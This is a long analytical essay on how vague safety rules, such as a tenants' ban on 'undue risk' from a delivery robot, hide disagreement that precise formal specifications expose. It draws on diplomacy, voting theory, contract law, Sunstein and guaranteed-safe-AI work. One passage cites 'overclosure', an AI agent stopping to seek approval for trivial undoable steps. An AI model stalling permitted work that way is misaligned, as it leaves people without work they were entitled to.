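# Constructive ambiguity in safety principles, and what happens when precise wording exposes disagreement

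## Agreeing on a sentence and agreeing on what it requires

Constructive ambiguity is the deliberate use of wording that each side in a negotiation can read in its own way, so that both can sign one text without settling every disagreement. The term comes from diplomacy, but something similar happens wherever people adopt a rule in broad terms, including safety rules for machines. People endorse a principle such as "avoid harm" or "keep risks reasonable", and each fills in the details privately. Their differences can go unnoticed for years, but they become hard to ignore when someone has to choose among the readings to turn the principle into a formal specification, a requirement in mathematics or logic that any modelled behaviour either meets or fails.

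Suppose an apartment building is about to let a robot carry parcels from the street door to the flats. The tenants' meeting unanimously adopts the rule that the delivery robot must not expose people to undue risk. A parent on the second floor thinks a risk is undue whenever it falls on someone who never agreed to bear it, especially a child. The building manager thinks the robot's risk is undue only if it is worse than the risk from the human couriers who already push trolleys through the lobby. A tenant with a bad hip, who can no longer carry her shopping upstairs, thinks a risk is undue when a cheap precaution would have removed it. She accepts whatever risk remains after that because she needs the service.

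Then, at half past three one afternoon, the robot crosses the lobby at walking pace just as the children come home from school. The parent thinks this breaks the rule. The manager sees nothing wrong, since a courier would have done the same. The tenant thinks the robot should have waited outside for ten minutes if it could. All three can honestly quote the rule in their support. The vote did settle some cases, though. Under all three interpretations, the robot may not charge down a corridor into somebody, and it may drive through a deserted basement at night.

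### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. Pehar's 2005 article *Diplomatic Ambiguity* gives the example "the spy put out the torch", which can mean that the spy displayed the torch or extinguished it. The reader knows both meanings but not which one applies, and a little more context will often settle it. The robot rule contains an ambiguity of this kind that probably nobody at the meeting noticed. "Expose people to undue risk" may refer to the risk to each person individually or the total risk to everyone in the building. A route that passes one ground-floor door forty times a day could keep the total risk low but still put the tenant behind that door at undue risk.

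A term is vague, by contrast, to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002), with no settled line between what it covers and what it does not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man 180 centimetres tall, for whom the question "is he tall?" has no absolute answer. It also notes that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and are not always consistent in their own answers. "Undue" is vague in the same way. A robot moving at a crawl poses no undue risk, and it is hard to believe that one extra centimetre per second could ever make the risk undue, yet enough of those increases bring the robot to a sprint. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox. In the classic version, given in Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018), a million grains make a heap and "heap" has no sharp boundary, so a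 single grain must also be a heap, which is absurd.

Generality is the least troublesome of these features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity gives the example "Jane's sister will come to visit." If Jane has several sisters, the sentence still has one meaning and leaves out which sister, though people sometimes call it ambiguous. The robot rule likewise doesn't specify the kind of machine, which might have wheels or legs and come from any maker. People are unlikely to quarrel over that, because everyone can see that the rule covers all of them.

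Specialists draw these boundaries differently. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, treats ambiguity and vagueness as distinct varieties of uncertainty about meaning, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts the vagueness of a word as a form of ambiguity, because one vague expression corresponds to many expressions that are more precise. Diplomats and lawyers commonly use "ambiguity" for both, including in the phrase "constructive ambiguity". Separating the two matters most to anyone who has to repair the wording, because resolving an ambiguity means choosing among a few meanings, while making a vague term precise means picking a point on a scale that has no natural cutoff.

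The parent, the manager and the tenant each have a private reading of the rule, meaning their own understanding of what it requires, which they may or may not have mentioned to the others. Private readings can differ harmlessly. If the robot only ever worked in the empty basement, all three people would give the same verdict on everything it did. A hidden disagreement exists when people all endorse a sentence but their private readings lead them to opposite verdicts on some case. Disambiguating the sentence means replacing it with one that has a single reading, such as "the robot may not enter the lobby while a child is there", or a version with a number in it, such as a ceiling on collisions per thousand trips. Even the sentence about the lobby leaves some vagueness in the word "child". Mahtani remarks that we have to look to the languages of logic and mathematics for terms with no vagueness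 at all.

### Who knows that the readings differ

Sometimes the drafters know that the parties agree only on the wording. Pehar describes treaty drafters who make an important provision ambiguous in the hope of meeting conflicting demands for the time being. Each party concentrates on a different meaning and hopes that the provision contains enough to satisfy it. The standard example is United Nations Security Council Resolution 242, on Israeli withdrawal after the 1967 war. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, applies the phrase "intentional ambiguity" to Resolution 1441, on Iraq's weapons. All fifteen members of the Council supported that resolution in November 2002, and it at first seemed to be a sign of new unity.

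In such cases the parties may be open with each other about the disagreement. Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* reported that the 1978 Camp David accords let Egypt and Israel each proclaim agreement while interpreting the words differently. The leaders spelled out some of those differences in letters that accompanied the text.

At the tenants' meeting, by contrast, nobody chose the word "undue" to cover a disagreement, because nobody knew there was one. The political scientist Eric Grynaviski argues that states can also cooperate without realizing that they disagree. In The Page 99 Test's *Eric Grynaviski's Constructive Illusions* (2014), a blog post about his own book, he borrows a phrase from the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, "a superb agreement based on complete misunderstanding". One of his cases, according to George Washington University's *Constructive Illusions*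 (2014), is US-Soviet cooperation from 1972 to 1979. He thinks that states that wrongly believe they understand each other are more likely to cooperate, and do so more productively, than states that really do, because real understanding can expose conflicts of interest, identity and ideology that nobody can resolve.

A worse possibility is that only one side knows the wording is ambiguous. François de Callières, whose eighteenth-century treatise on negotiation Pehar quotes, traced disputes over treaties to the "ignorance of one of the contracting parties, and the dexterity of the other". Fred Iklé, a twentieth-century writer on negotiation, thought that Stalin had used the Yalta Declaration in this way to justify the Soviet takeover of Poland. But it is hard to establish afterwards what each side knew. Pehar notes that Averell Harriman, a close aide to President Roosevelt, remembered Yalta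 differently. By Harriman's account, Roosevelt knew about the ambiguities too, and did not mind them so long as he could offer an interpretation that suited American interests.

The effect of a precise draft on its readers depends on how their disagreement came to be hidden. Negotiators who chose a vague clause on purpose learn little from the draft, but they can no longer use the clause to hide their disagreement. The tenants would discover that they had never agreed about the lobby.

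### Disagreement about words and disagreement about what to do

Some disputes, but not all, end once people define their terms. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, mentions the puzzle of how two people can have the same idea of a unicorn. The puzzle goes away once we separate "idea" as an event in a particular mind from "idea" as a concept that many minds can share. A dispute in the apartment building could end the same way. Suppose the manager calls the risk on a new route high and the parent calls it low, but the manager means the chance that the robot brushes against someone and the parent means the chance that someone gets hurt. Once they realize this, they have nothing left to argue about.

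The disagreement over "undue" would remain even if the parent's sense and the manager's sense had separate words and both people used both words correctly. They would still differ over whether the robot should cross the lobby at half past three. A fair test is to drop the contested word and ask directly about the case. If the two still disagree, their disagreement was about what should be done. Bach warns that gratuitous claims of ambiguity can make for overly simple solutions, and "we just mean different things by undue" would be a good example.

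How far a dispute over a vague word is verbal also depends on one's theory of vagueness. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) describes three positions and applies them to debates about whether AI systems are safe. Epistemicists believe that every property has a sharp boundary, even if nobody knows where it is. On that view, the parent and the manager disagree about a fact, and more information might show that one of them is wrong. Ontic incomparabilists believe that even someone who knew everything about the universe would have no objective reason to prefer one boundary to another. Semantic indeterminists believe that a word is only as definite as the agreement of the community that uses it, so Persians and Romans could set different boundaries for "heap" without disagreeing about the sand.

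Dobbe and colleagues think none of these positions is enough by itself. They conclude that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve the vagueness of "safe", and that people with a stake in the system have to deliberate about it. The heap example makes their conclusion easier to accept. Persians and Romans can each keep their own word for a heap, but the people in the building share one robot and one lobby, so they need to agree on what counts as safe there.

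### What a proof of safety needs

People are under the most pressure to choose one reading of a rule when they want to prove that a machine obeys it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches with that aim. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in AI systems on which lives may depend, and they want such systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components.

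The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the delivery robot, it would cover the layout of the lobby, the robot's speed and braking distance, and the people. Since nobody can predict exactly what a child will do, the model may include a set of possible behaviours, and the guarantee has to hold for each of them. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails.

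If the parent and the manager disagree about how often children run across the lobby, their dispute is about the world model, and a week of counting might settle it. If they accept the same figures and still disagree about the robot, their dispute is about the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues state the scheme formally in an appendix. A policy, π, gives a probability distribution over the robot's next action for every history of observations and actions. A world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the robot observes. The specification, ψ, assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in some permissible set.

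Because ψ is a function, it returns a value for every policy in every world model, and each value lies either inside or outside the permissible set, regardless of who is asked. The verifier may only be able to estimate the value, but that uncertainty doesn't make the rule itself ambiguous. Under the tenants' rule, the robot might run for years before anyone raised the question of half past three. A specification fixes the answer when someone writes it, along with the answers for every other situation in the model, including those nobody has thought about.

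This causes no difficulty in a good deal of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, and that robots can already have probabilistic guarantees against collisions. Open-ended settings are harder. The specification in their household robot example is still in ordinary English and includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", a phrase the tenants could have adopted just as readily. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and has controversial edge cases.

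Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a formal definition of harm. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility for what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Whether the robot harms a child who has to jump out of its way therefore depends on the default. If the default is a lobby without machines, the robot has harmed the child, but perhaps not if the default is a lobby full of couriers and trolleys, where people jump aside every day. The parent and the manager could both accept the definition, but they would then disagree about the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point and say it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

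The framework allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, so an engineer could check the robot against all three tenants' readings and require it to pass each one. This accommodates disagreement, but someone still has to decide which readings belong in the set, how much weight each gets and which scores are good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of risk criteria to collective deliberation, which would again require something like the tenants' meeting.

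### Where the term comes from

Writers usually credit "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state from 1973 to 1977. Brookings' *When Ambiguity is Destructive*, an opinion piece on the Israeli-Palestinian talks of 2013 and 2014, dates his first use of the technique to the 1970s. Kissinger used the phrase during the negotiations between Egypt and Israel after the war of October 1973, when the two governments signed a clause about returning to earlier ceasefire lines. Egypt read it as a demand that Israel go back to those lines, while Israel read it as a promise to talk. The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* describes the general method as adopting an expression so ambiguous that both parties can accept it, typically without giving up their contradictory positions.

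The practice is much older than the name, as Callières's complaint shows. Kissinger had not always thought well of it. His earlier book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, which Pehar quotes, described ambiguity as part of the Soviet challenge, a way of distorting the West's own language to make Western governments hesitate.

Whether the ambiguity is constructive is still in dispute. The Brookings piece argues that between Israelis and Palestinians it only caused confusion and eroded trust, whereas the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree at one level and leave another unsettled. For anyone writing a specification, the dispute comes down to two questions: when does replacing a shared sentence with a precise one break the agreement, and if it breaks, have the parties lost an arrangement that was working or found out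 in time that they never had one?

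## When making a rule precise breaks an agreement and when it does not

People who read a rule differently can still agree on a precise version of it. The parent might want the robot out of the lobby whenever children are there, and the manager might want it to come and go like a courier, but both might accept a robot that waits outside for ten minutes at half past three. Whether precision breaks their agreement depends on which versions each would accept, and people will usually accept more than their first choice.

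A person's acceptance set contains all the precise versions of a rule that the person would agree to. Let R be the set of precise readings that a vague sentence permits, and A₁ to Aₙ the acceptance sets of n people. Everyone can agree to the vague sentence as long as R overlaps with each Aᵢ separately, so that each person finds at least one acceptable reading, though not necessarily the same one. A precise rule has only one reading, so to keep everyone's agreement it must come from the intersection R ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, which contains the readings that everyone accepts. If that intersection is empty, every precise reading is unacceptable to at least one person. If it contains even one rule, people can start from n different readings and still settle on that rule.

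The English case Raffles v. Wichelhaus (1864) shows the difference between how people read an agreement and what they would accept. As *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts it, two men made a contract for cotton to travel on a ship called Peerless. Two ships had that name, and the men later claimed to have meant different ones. The court found both readings equally reasonable and held the contract unenforceable. The men read the contract differently, but they might still have been able to agree on a ship. Naming the ship in the contract would have preserved the deal if either man had been willing to accept the other's choice, but would have prevented it if each insisted on his own.

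### One hundred people and a single number

Suppose 100 people live or work in the apartment building, and a formal version of their rule needs a limit on the yearly probability that the robot injures any given person. (The numbers are illustrative.) Thirty people accept any limit of 1 in a million or stricter. Forty-five accept limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. They think a looser limit would be dangerous and a stricter one would make the robot too slow and expensive to be worth having. The other 25, mostly people who cannot carry their own shopping, accept limits from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

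All 100 endorse the sentence about undue risk, because each can find an acceptable limit among its readings. The precise limits do worse:

| Yearly limit per person | The 30 | The 45 | The 25 | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | accept | accept | reject | 75 |
| 1 in 100,000 | reject | accept | accept | 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | reject | reject | accept | 25 |

No limit keeps more than 75 people in the agreement. Nobody changed their mind when a number replaced the sentence. The group of 30 and the group of 25 never had an acceptable limit in common, but they could agree to the sentence without noticing this.

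Now suppose the building's owner offers to pay the extra cost of a robot certified for 1 in a million. The 25 then accept that limit too, so all 100 people agree on it. Their preferred readings are as far apart as before. The 25 still think 1 in 10,000 would have been safe enough, and some of the 30 would have preferred 1 in ten million. The agreement survives because one number is now in everyone's acceptance set.

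The dispute over the limit is about what to do, not what the words mean. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) makes a similar distinction in formal logic. In its models, agents can interpret the same sentence differently or start from different beliefs, and some disagreements that come from different starting beliefs have no equivalent in a model where only the interpretations differ.

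The figure of 100 supporters for the vague sentence also rests on the generous assumption that people will sign if they like one of its readings. Someone who expects the robot's manufacturer to choose the reading will sign only if they accept every permitted reading. In the example nobody accepts all three limits, so if everyone expected this, the vague sentence would get no votes. This may be one reason why *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support.

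One side may also have a reason to keep a contract vague if the other is wary of ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) consider terms such as a builder's duty to use "superior materials". They assume that the worker chooses the action with the best worst-case result. The other party can then gain from ambiguity, and the gain can be arbitrarily large, but it disappears if the worker can choose at random among actions. Such a contract may last for years for reasons that have little to do with agreement.

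### Finding the people who cannot agree

Voting theorists have studied the same structure. In *Voting in agreeable societies*, Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008) give each voter an "approval set" of acceptable positions and ask when some position will satisfy everyone, or a large share of voters. One of their examples is a household choosing a thermostat setting when each person finds a certain range of temperatures comfortable.

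If the choice is a single number and each person accepts an unbroken range, then one number suits everybody whenever every pair of people has an acceptable number in common. This is because the highest lower end and the lowest upper end belong to people whose ranges overlap. The highest lower end therefore cannot lie above the lowest upper end, and any number from one to the other falls within everybody's range. This is the simplest case of a theorem that Eduard Helly proved in 1913. If the people in the building cannot agree on one limit, then some pair of them must share no acceptable limit. Here, any one of the 30 and any one of the 25 form such a pair.

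That shortcut can fail when the rule has to settle two numbers. Suppose it must fix the robot's speed and its daily hours in the lobby. The manager insists on at least 4 kilometres an hour, so that the robot doesn't block the way, and the tenant with the bad hip needs at least 4 hours of service. The parent will accept any combination in which the two figures add up to no more than 7. The parent and the manager can agree on 4 kilometres an hour for 3 hours, the parent and the tenant on 3 kilometres an hour for 4 hours, and the manager and the tenant on 4 kilometres an hour for 4 hours. Each pair could therefore reach agreement in private, but all three could not agree in a meeting, because the manager's and the tenant's minimums add up to 8.

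Helly's theorem covers this case too, but with two numbers we have to check every group of three people, and with d numbers every group of d + 1. Checking pairs is still enough if each person sets a range for each number independently of the other numbers, because the argument for a single number then applies to each one separately.

All these results require acceptance sets without gaps or dents. *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) explains this condition, called convexity, as a demand that voters be reasonable: anyone who accepts two positions also accepts every compromise between them. Reasonable people can fail to meet it. Once the owner subsidizes the certified robot, the 25 accept both 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 but reject 1 in 300,000, which would bring them a slower robot and no subsidy. Their acceptance set now has two pieces. *Double-interval societies* (2013) shows that,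 with sets like this, even when every two people share an acceptable option, there may be none that everyone accepts. Some option is still guaranteed the approval of more than 26.8 per cent.

### Trading, combining and splitting

When no version of a clause suits everyone, people can add something else to the bargain, as the owner did with the subsidy. The 25 had refused an injury limit of 1 in a million on its own, but the same limit became acceptable to them with the subsidy. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, propose research on AI systems that would help people find such packages when further discussion cannot bring their beliefs or values closer. They compare this to a chief executive resolving an impasse among directors by finding a plan that meets each director's concerns to some extent.

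Differences of belief can even help people agree. If the parent expects many children to run across the lobby and the manager expects few, they can agree to count for two weeks and use the result to choose between a strict limit and a loose one, since each expects to win. Critch and Krueger cite earlier work on when a plan of this kind is the best available in everyone's own judgment before it begins. After the count, though, one of them will have lost and may want to reopen the question.

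Trading has other limits. No subsidy will enlarge the acceptance set of a parent who refuses on principle to exchange a child's safety for cheaper deliveries. People also have a reason to exaggerate their objections once objections win concessions, so Critch and Krueger want incentives under which nobody regrets having been candid. They also warn that techniques for finding agreeable plans could be used to manipulate people into agreeing.

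Another response to an empty intersection is to hold the robot to every reading at once, which for safety limits means adopting the strictest. This satisfies people who fear that the rule is too loose, but not those who find it too strict. If one of the 30 reads "undue" as anything above 1 in ten million, a robot that meets every reading has to meet that figure, and then only the 30 still support the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly describe "conservative" specifications as sufficient for safety but not necessary.

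In the conceptual paper *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) note that if the possible actions stay the same and no condition on them is loosened, no new action becomes permitted. They use "overclosure" for limits that are too narrow for the policy and the risk involved, as when an AI agent stops to ask for approval of a trivial step that it could easily undo. A delivery robot that never moved would comply with a ban on "undue risk" under most readings of the phrase, but it would deliver nothing.

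The combined readings may also be impossible to follow. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, one policy requires an AI agent to consult a source that another policy forbids it to open. In the lobby, the parent might require the robot to stop whenever a child comes within two metres, while the manager forbids it to stop in a doorway, to keep fire escape routes clear. If a child walks up to the robot in a doorway, the robot has no permitted action. Ranking the two rules would resolve the conflict, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "rulebook" for self-driving cars in which the rules have an order. But the parent and the manager would have to agree on the ranking.

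Software can find some of these conflicts in advance. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, translated 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood, into logic. They used an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or proves that none exist. The solver found that the 64 requirements could all hold together. That is a fairly weak test, because it passes if even one state satisfies every requirement. The doorway rules would pass too, since both hold when the robot is alone in the hall. To catch the conflict, an engineer would have to check whether the robot has a permitted action in every situation it can reach.

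The solver also flagged two requirements as redundant. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the first never applies when the second is met. Hall and Eiers treat this as a reason for an engineer to review the rules, since one may be too strong. In a negotiated text, it could also mean that a clause one party fought for will never apply.

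The people in the building could also use different limits in different places or at different times. Each of the 100 people would accept at least one of two limits, 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. Mathematicians call the smallest number of options that gives everyone an acceptable one the piercing number, and it need not be large. Berg and colleagues' proofs imply that on a single scale, two options are enough if, among any three people, at least two can agree. For rules with several numbers, *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (2017) discusses Hadwiger and Debrunner's 1957 conjecture that similar conditions cap the number of options needed at a level that does not depend on the number of people.

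That arithmetic assumes each person can live under the limit they chose. This would be possible if they lived in separate wings with a robot each, but the parent and the tenant with the bad hip use the same lobby. Splitting by time may work better, with a strict limit when school ends and a looser one at night, provided the parent doesn't mind what the robot does at midnight and the tenant can wait for her groceries. If both insist on their own limit at half past three, there is still no limit for that hour that they would both accept.

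Each new boundary between contexts also needs a definition. Two of the hemodialysis requirements set thresholds for detecting air in the blood line, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". When Hall and Eiers had a language model translate them repeatedly, the translations disagreed at exactly 200, where both ranges apply. The same problem would arise at the start and end of "school hours", and the rule would also need a fallback for unforeseen situations. Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car has one, a smaller core of safety requirements that applies outside the scenarios its designers planned for.

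### Differences that a machine never meets

Some differences between readings do no harm, as with the robot in the empty basement. Suppose the rule limits the robot to a walking pace, which the parent takes to mean at most 4 kilometres an hour and the manager at most 6. If the motor cannot drive the robot faster than 3, the robot complies under both readings whatever it does. More generally, if two readings allow exactly the same behaviours among those a system can reach in the world model, they differ only in wording for that system. The parent and the manager can adopt either reading, unless they care about the precedent it sets for the next robot.

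A verifier can check for this by searching for a situation that one reading allows and the other forbids. Hall and Eiers built such a check for their 64 requirements. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, independently write five formal versions of each requirement. For each pair of versions, they then used a solver to look for a state that was consistent with the basic facts about the machine and satisfied one version but not the other. If there was no such state, the versions were equivalent. Otherwise the solver returned one. For a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C, for example, it returned the endpoints, because one version included both, one excluded both, and one included only 40°C.

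Twelve of the 64 requirements produced versions that differed in this way. The language model then used the disputed states to reword each of the twelve until all five versions matched, and the software passed the new wording to a human for review. The final agreement is among samples from one language model, not among doctors or patients. To use the method on the lobby rule, an engineer would need formal versions of what the parent and the manager think. The solver could then produce a specific case for the two of them to argue about, which would probably be more useful than discussing the word "undue" again. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems could generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ.

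The check can miss a difference that the model leaves out. In another test, Hall and Eiers altered each of the 64 requirements and compared it with the original. The solver told 63 of the pairs apart but missed the last because the model's variables could not express the difference. The model also represents the machine by its current state, so a rule such as "the pump stops and remains stopped" loses its reference to time. In the apartment building, a model without the ramp at the back door would show the robot never exceeding 3 kilometres an hour, so the parent and the manager would not discover that their readings differ until the robot rolled down the ramp at 5 kilometres an hour.

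A cautious modeller can include more behaviour than the robot will show. If two readings agree across this larger set, they agree on the real behaviour within it. The drawback is false alarms, when the readings disagree only about situations that never arise. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how quickly small errors add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million, that guaranteed probability falls to about 37 per cent after a million steps, which a robot making one decision a second would take in under twelve days.

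*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that researchers can now learn world models with a measurable error, which would at least give a value for ε. But accurate prediction is not enough for safety, and Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews how mistakes in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions.

Two formal readings of a sentence can also agree with each other and both miss what it meant. *claimcheck* (2026) presents a software contract that repeats every word of its requirement, yet a program could satisfy the contract by returning zero. To catch such errors, the tool has a language model describe the contract in plain English, then compares that description with the original requirement. The model isn't shown the requirement first because it would tend to echo it.

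### When one precise clause unsettles the rest

The discussion so far has assumed that acceptance sets stay fixed while people argue over the wording. Work on contracts gives a reason to doubt this. In *More Is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024) ask why parties leave out events they could easily foresee and describe, such as a breach of the contract. Their answer is that a clause about one event gives both sides something to argue from when a different event occurs, whereas the usual explanation is that clauses cost money to write.

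In their model, a buyer and a seller always trade a basic product and sometimes need an add-on. The contract can set a price for the add-on in an event E that a court could verify. If they need the add-on outside E, they have to renegotiate, and each feels entitled to a share ½(1 + β) of the gain, G. If β is 0, both think an even split is fair, and as β approaches 1, each feels entitled to nearly all of the gain. Someone who gets less than they feel entitled to retaliates by doing the job in a way that hurts the other side but keeps to the letter of the contract. With an even split, the total damage is θβG, where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly grievance turns into damage.

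In one case outside E, the add-on costs the seller 40 and is worth 50 to the buyer, and β is 0. With no clause about E, both consider 45 a fair price. Now suppose a clause sets a price of 8 in event E. E covers two situations: the add-on costs the seller 6 in the first and 9 in the second, and in both the buyer values it at 4 more than it costs. When the case outside E arises, the seller recalls the first situation, in which the clause allowed a profit of 2. The gain is now 10 instead of 4, and half the increase is 3, so the seller expects a profit of 5 and a price of 45. The buyer recalls the second situation, in which the seller lost 1, and by the same reasoning expects a price of 42. Changing the price in the clause doesn't help. If it is 11, for example, the buyer is content with 45, but the seller wants 48.

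People with similar ideas of fairness therefore have the most to lose from spelling things out. Without the clause, they would have easily settled the cases it doesn't cover, but the clause gives them something to quarrel about. People with very different ideas do better with the clause, because it prevents a quarrel inside E and their quarrels outside E are already about as bad as they can get. A clause about a narrowly defined event usually does little harm, though it can if far more is at stake in that event than in the cases outside it.

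The people in the building could run into the same problem. Suppose they agree on a strict limit for the lobby at half past three, and the robot then starts crossing the courtyard. The parent argues that children play there too, so the same limit should apply. The manager replies that the group named only the lobby, so it can't have meant to restrict the robot in the courtyard. Both are arguing from a clause that everyone accepted, and no one could have predicted the dispute by testing the acceptance sets for the lobby.

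Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart say their model covers contracts that are clear but leave events out, and that it ignores ambiguous terms and the courts that interpret them, so it supports vague wording only by analogy. They do suggest one direct application, to takeover agreements, which often let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the target's business without listing what would count. A list would give each side examples to argue from whenever an unlisted event occurred, whereas the general phrase favours neither side.

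## The case for leaving a term unsettled

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue for leaving events out of a contract between two people who trade with each other, while Cass Sunstein's case for incompletely theorized agreements starts from a whole society. He asks how law is possible when the people who live under it and the judges who apply it disagree sharply about what is good and what is right. He begins his answer by observing that people rarely theorize a subject completely, which would mean accepting a general theory and every step from it to a concrete conclusion. People who agree have nearly always left something open, and what they leave open matters a great deal.

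### A principle without the cases, or a result without the reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) describes two kinds of these agreements. People may accept an abstract formula, such as equality under the law, without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases. Sunstein considers this kind of agreement crucial to writing a constitution. People may also accept a particular doctrine or practice without agreeing on the reasons for it, which he considers crucial to living under a constitution.

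People often agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, observes that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and that they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. American legislators have often managed to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing in general terms, for instance that regulation should be "feasible" or should provide "a margin of safety". They left officials who had taken no part in the bargain to decide how wide the margin should be. The tenants did much the same when they voted against undue risk, except that they appointed nobody to fill in the details.

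People can also agree on a result while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think we owe something to nature, some because the species keep an ecosystem stable, and some because an obscure plant may turn out to contain a medicine. They can all support the same law. In the apartment building, the parent, the manager and the tenant with the bad hip could agree that the robot should wait outside for ten minutes when school ends. The parent would support this because the children never agreed to bear the risk, the manager because a sensible courier would avoid the crowd too, and the tenant because the precaution takes only ten minutes. The waiting rule is in all three acceptance sets. An engineer could also write it into a formal specification unchanged, because a specification covers what the robot may do and doesn't include anyone's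 reasons.

Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) mainly discusses how people can agree on results while disagreeing on principles. Judges have to decide who wins, whatever they think about justice. According to the abstract, when participants in legal disputes disagree on an abstraction, "they move to a level of greater particularity". Sunstein contrasts this with the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in how people who disagree on particulars can agree on abstractions. A vague safety principle resembles this second kind of agreement, which Sunstein accepts also happens.

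His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Sentences also risked creeping upwards, as one commissioner after another insisted that the crime at hand was worse than those already on the list. Others proposed setting sentences by their deterrent effect, but there was no evidence that small differences in punishment prevented crime. The commissioners abandoned both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had imposed in the past. They could have agreed much sooner that punishment should be fair, but every judge would then have had to work out what a fair sentence was.

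### Sunstein's reasons and the limits he admits

Sunstein gives several reasons for settling results without settling the theory behind them. The most obvious is stability, since a society could hardly hold together if its deepest disagreements came up in every dispute. Silence can also show respect. People who disagree about the Middle East sometimes agree not to discuss it much, and Sunstein thinks judges should likewise avoid attacking a litigant's deepest convictions when they can decide the case without doing so. He adds that a narrow ruling does less harm to the losing side, who "lose a decision, but not the world," because the court hasn't rejected their theory and they may win another time.

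He also distrusts large theories because people value many different things, so a theory that derives the whole of free speech from autonomy, or from democracy, will go wrong in some cases. Moral views change, too. If lawyers had once settled on a complete theory of equality, they would have frozen the law at that moment. Because they hadn't, they could later ask whether discrimination by sex, age or disability was like discrimination by race. He also points out that judges have many cases and little time, and that they must treat earlier decisions as fixed points. An ambitious theory would require them to disregard many of these decisions.

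Sunstein calls these virtues partial. People can agree completely on what a bad rule means. His example is a ban on work for anyone under twenty. Everybody would understand it, but it would be neither just nor efficient. The Sentencing Commission may have carried the ignorance or prejudice of past judges into its guidelines. He also thinks that people should challenge a deep conviction if it depends on a plain error of fact or logic or denies the basic dignity of some human beings, or if they cannot resolve a genuine problem in any other way. The last exception could cover many safety rules. The tenants, for example, may be unable to decide about the lobby without asking whether a child who never agreed to a risk counts for more than an adult who did.

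The restraint he recommends is also mainly for judges, who were not elected to carry out a theory of justice. He sees no taboo on arguing from first principles in democratic politics, and he mentions the movements behind the American Civil War and the New Deal as examples of the effects such arguments can have. The judges' reasons for restraint do not automatically apply to a tenants' meeting or a parliament.

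### Why negotiators accept vague terms

Diplomats have their own reasons for using vague wording. The most pressing is that it lets the parties stop arguing and start work. Mikhail Troitskiy, a political analyst, argues in PONARS Eurasia's *The Case for Ambiguous Agreements in U.S.-Russian Relations* that two sides who want opposite outcomes will find it easier to show commitment to a process than to find a clear-cut solution. He suggests that they allow reasonable differences of interpretation instead of seeking full clarity. In his chapter in Zartman's *How Negotiations End* (2019), he argues that ambiguity can help the parties finish the last phase of talks and can even form the basis of a workable solution. According to PONARS Eurasia, his cases are the 1990 talks about NATO and German reunification, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine and the Iran nuclear deal.

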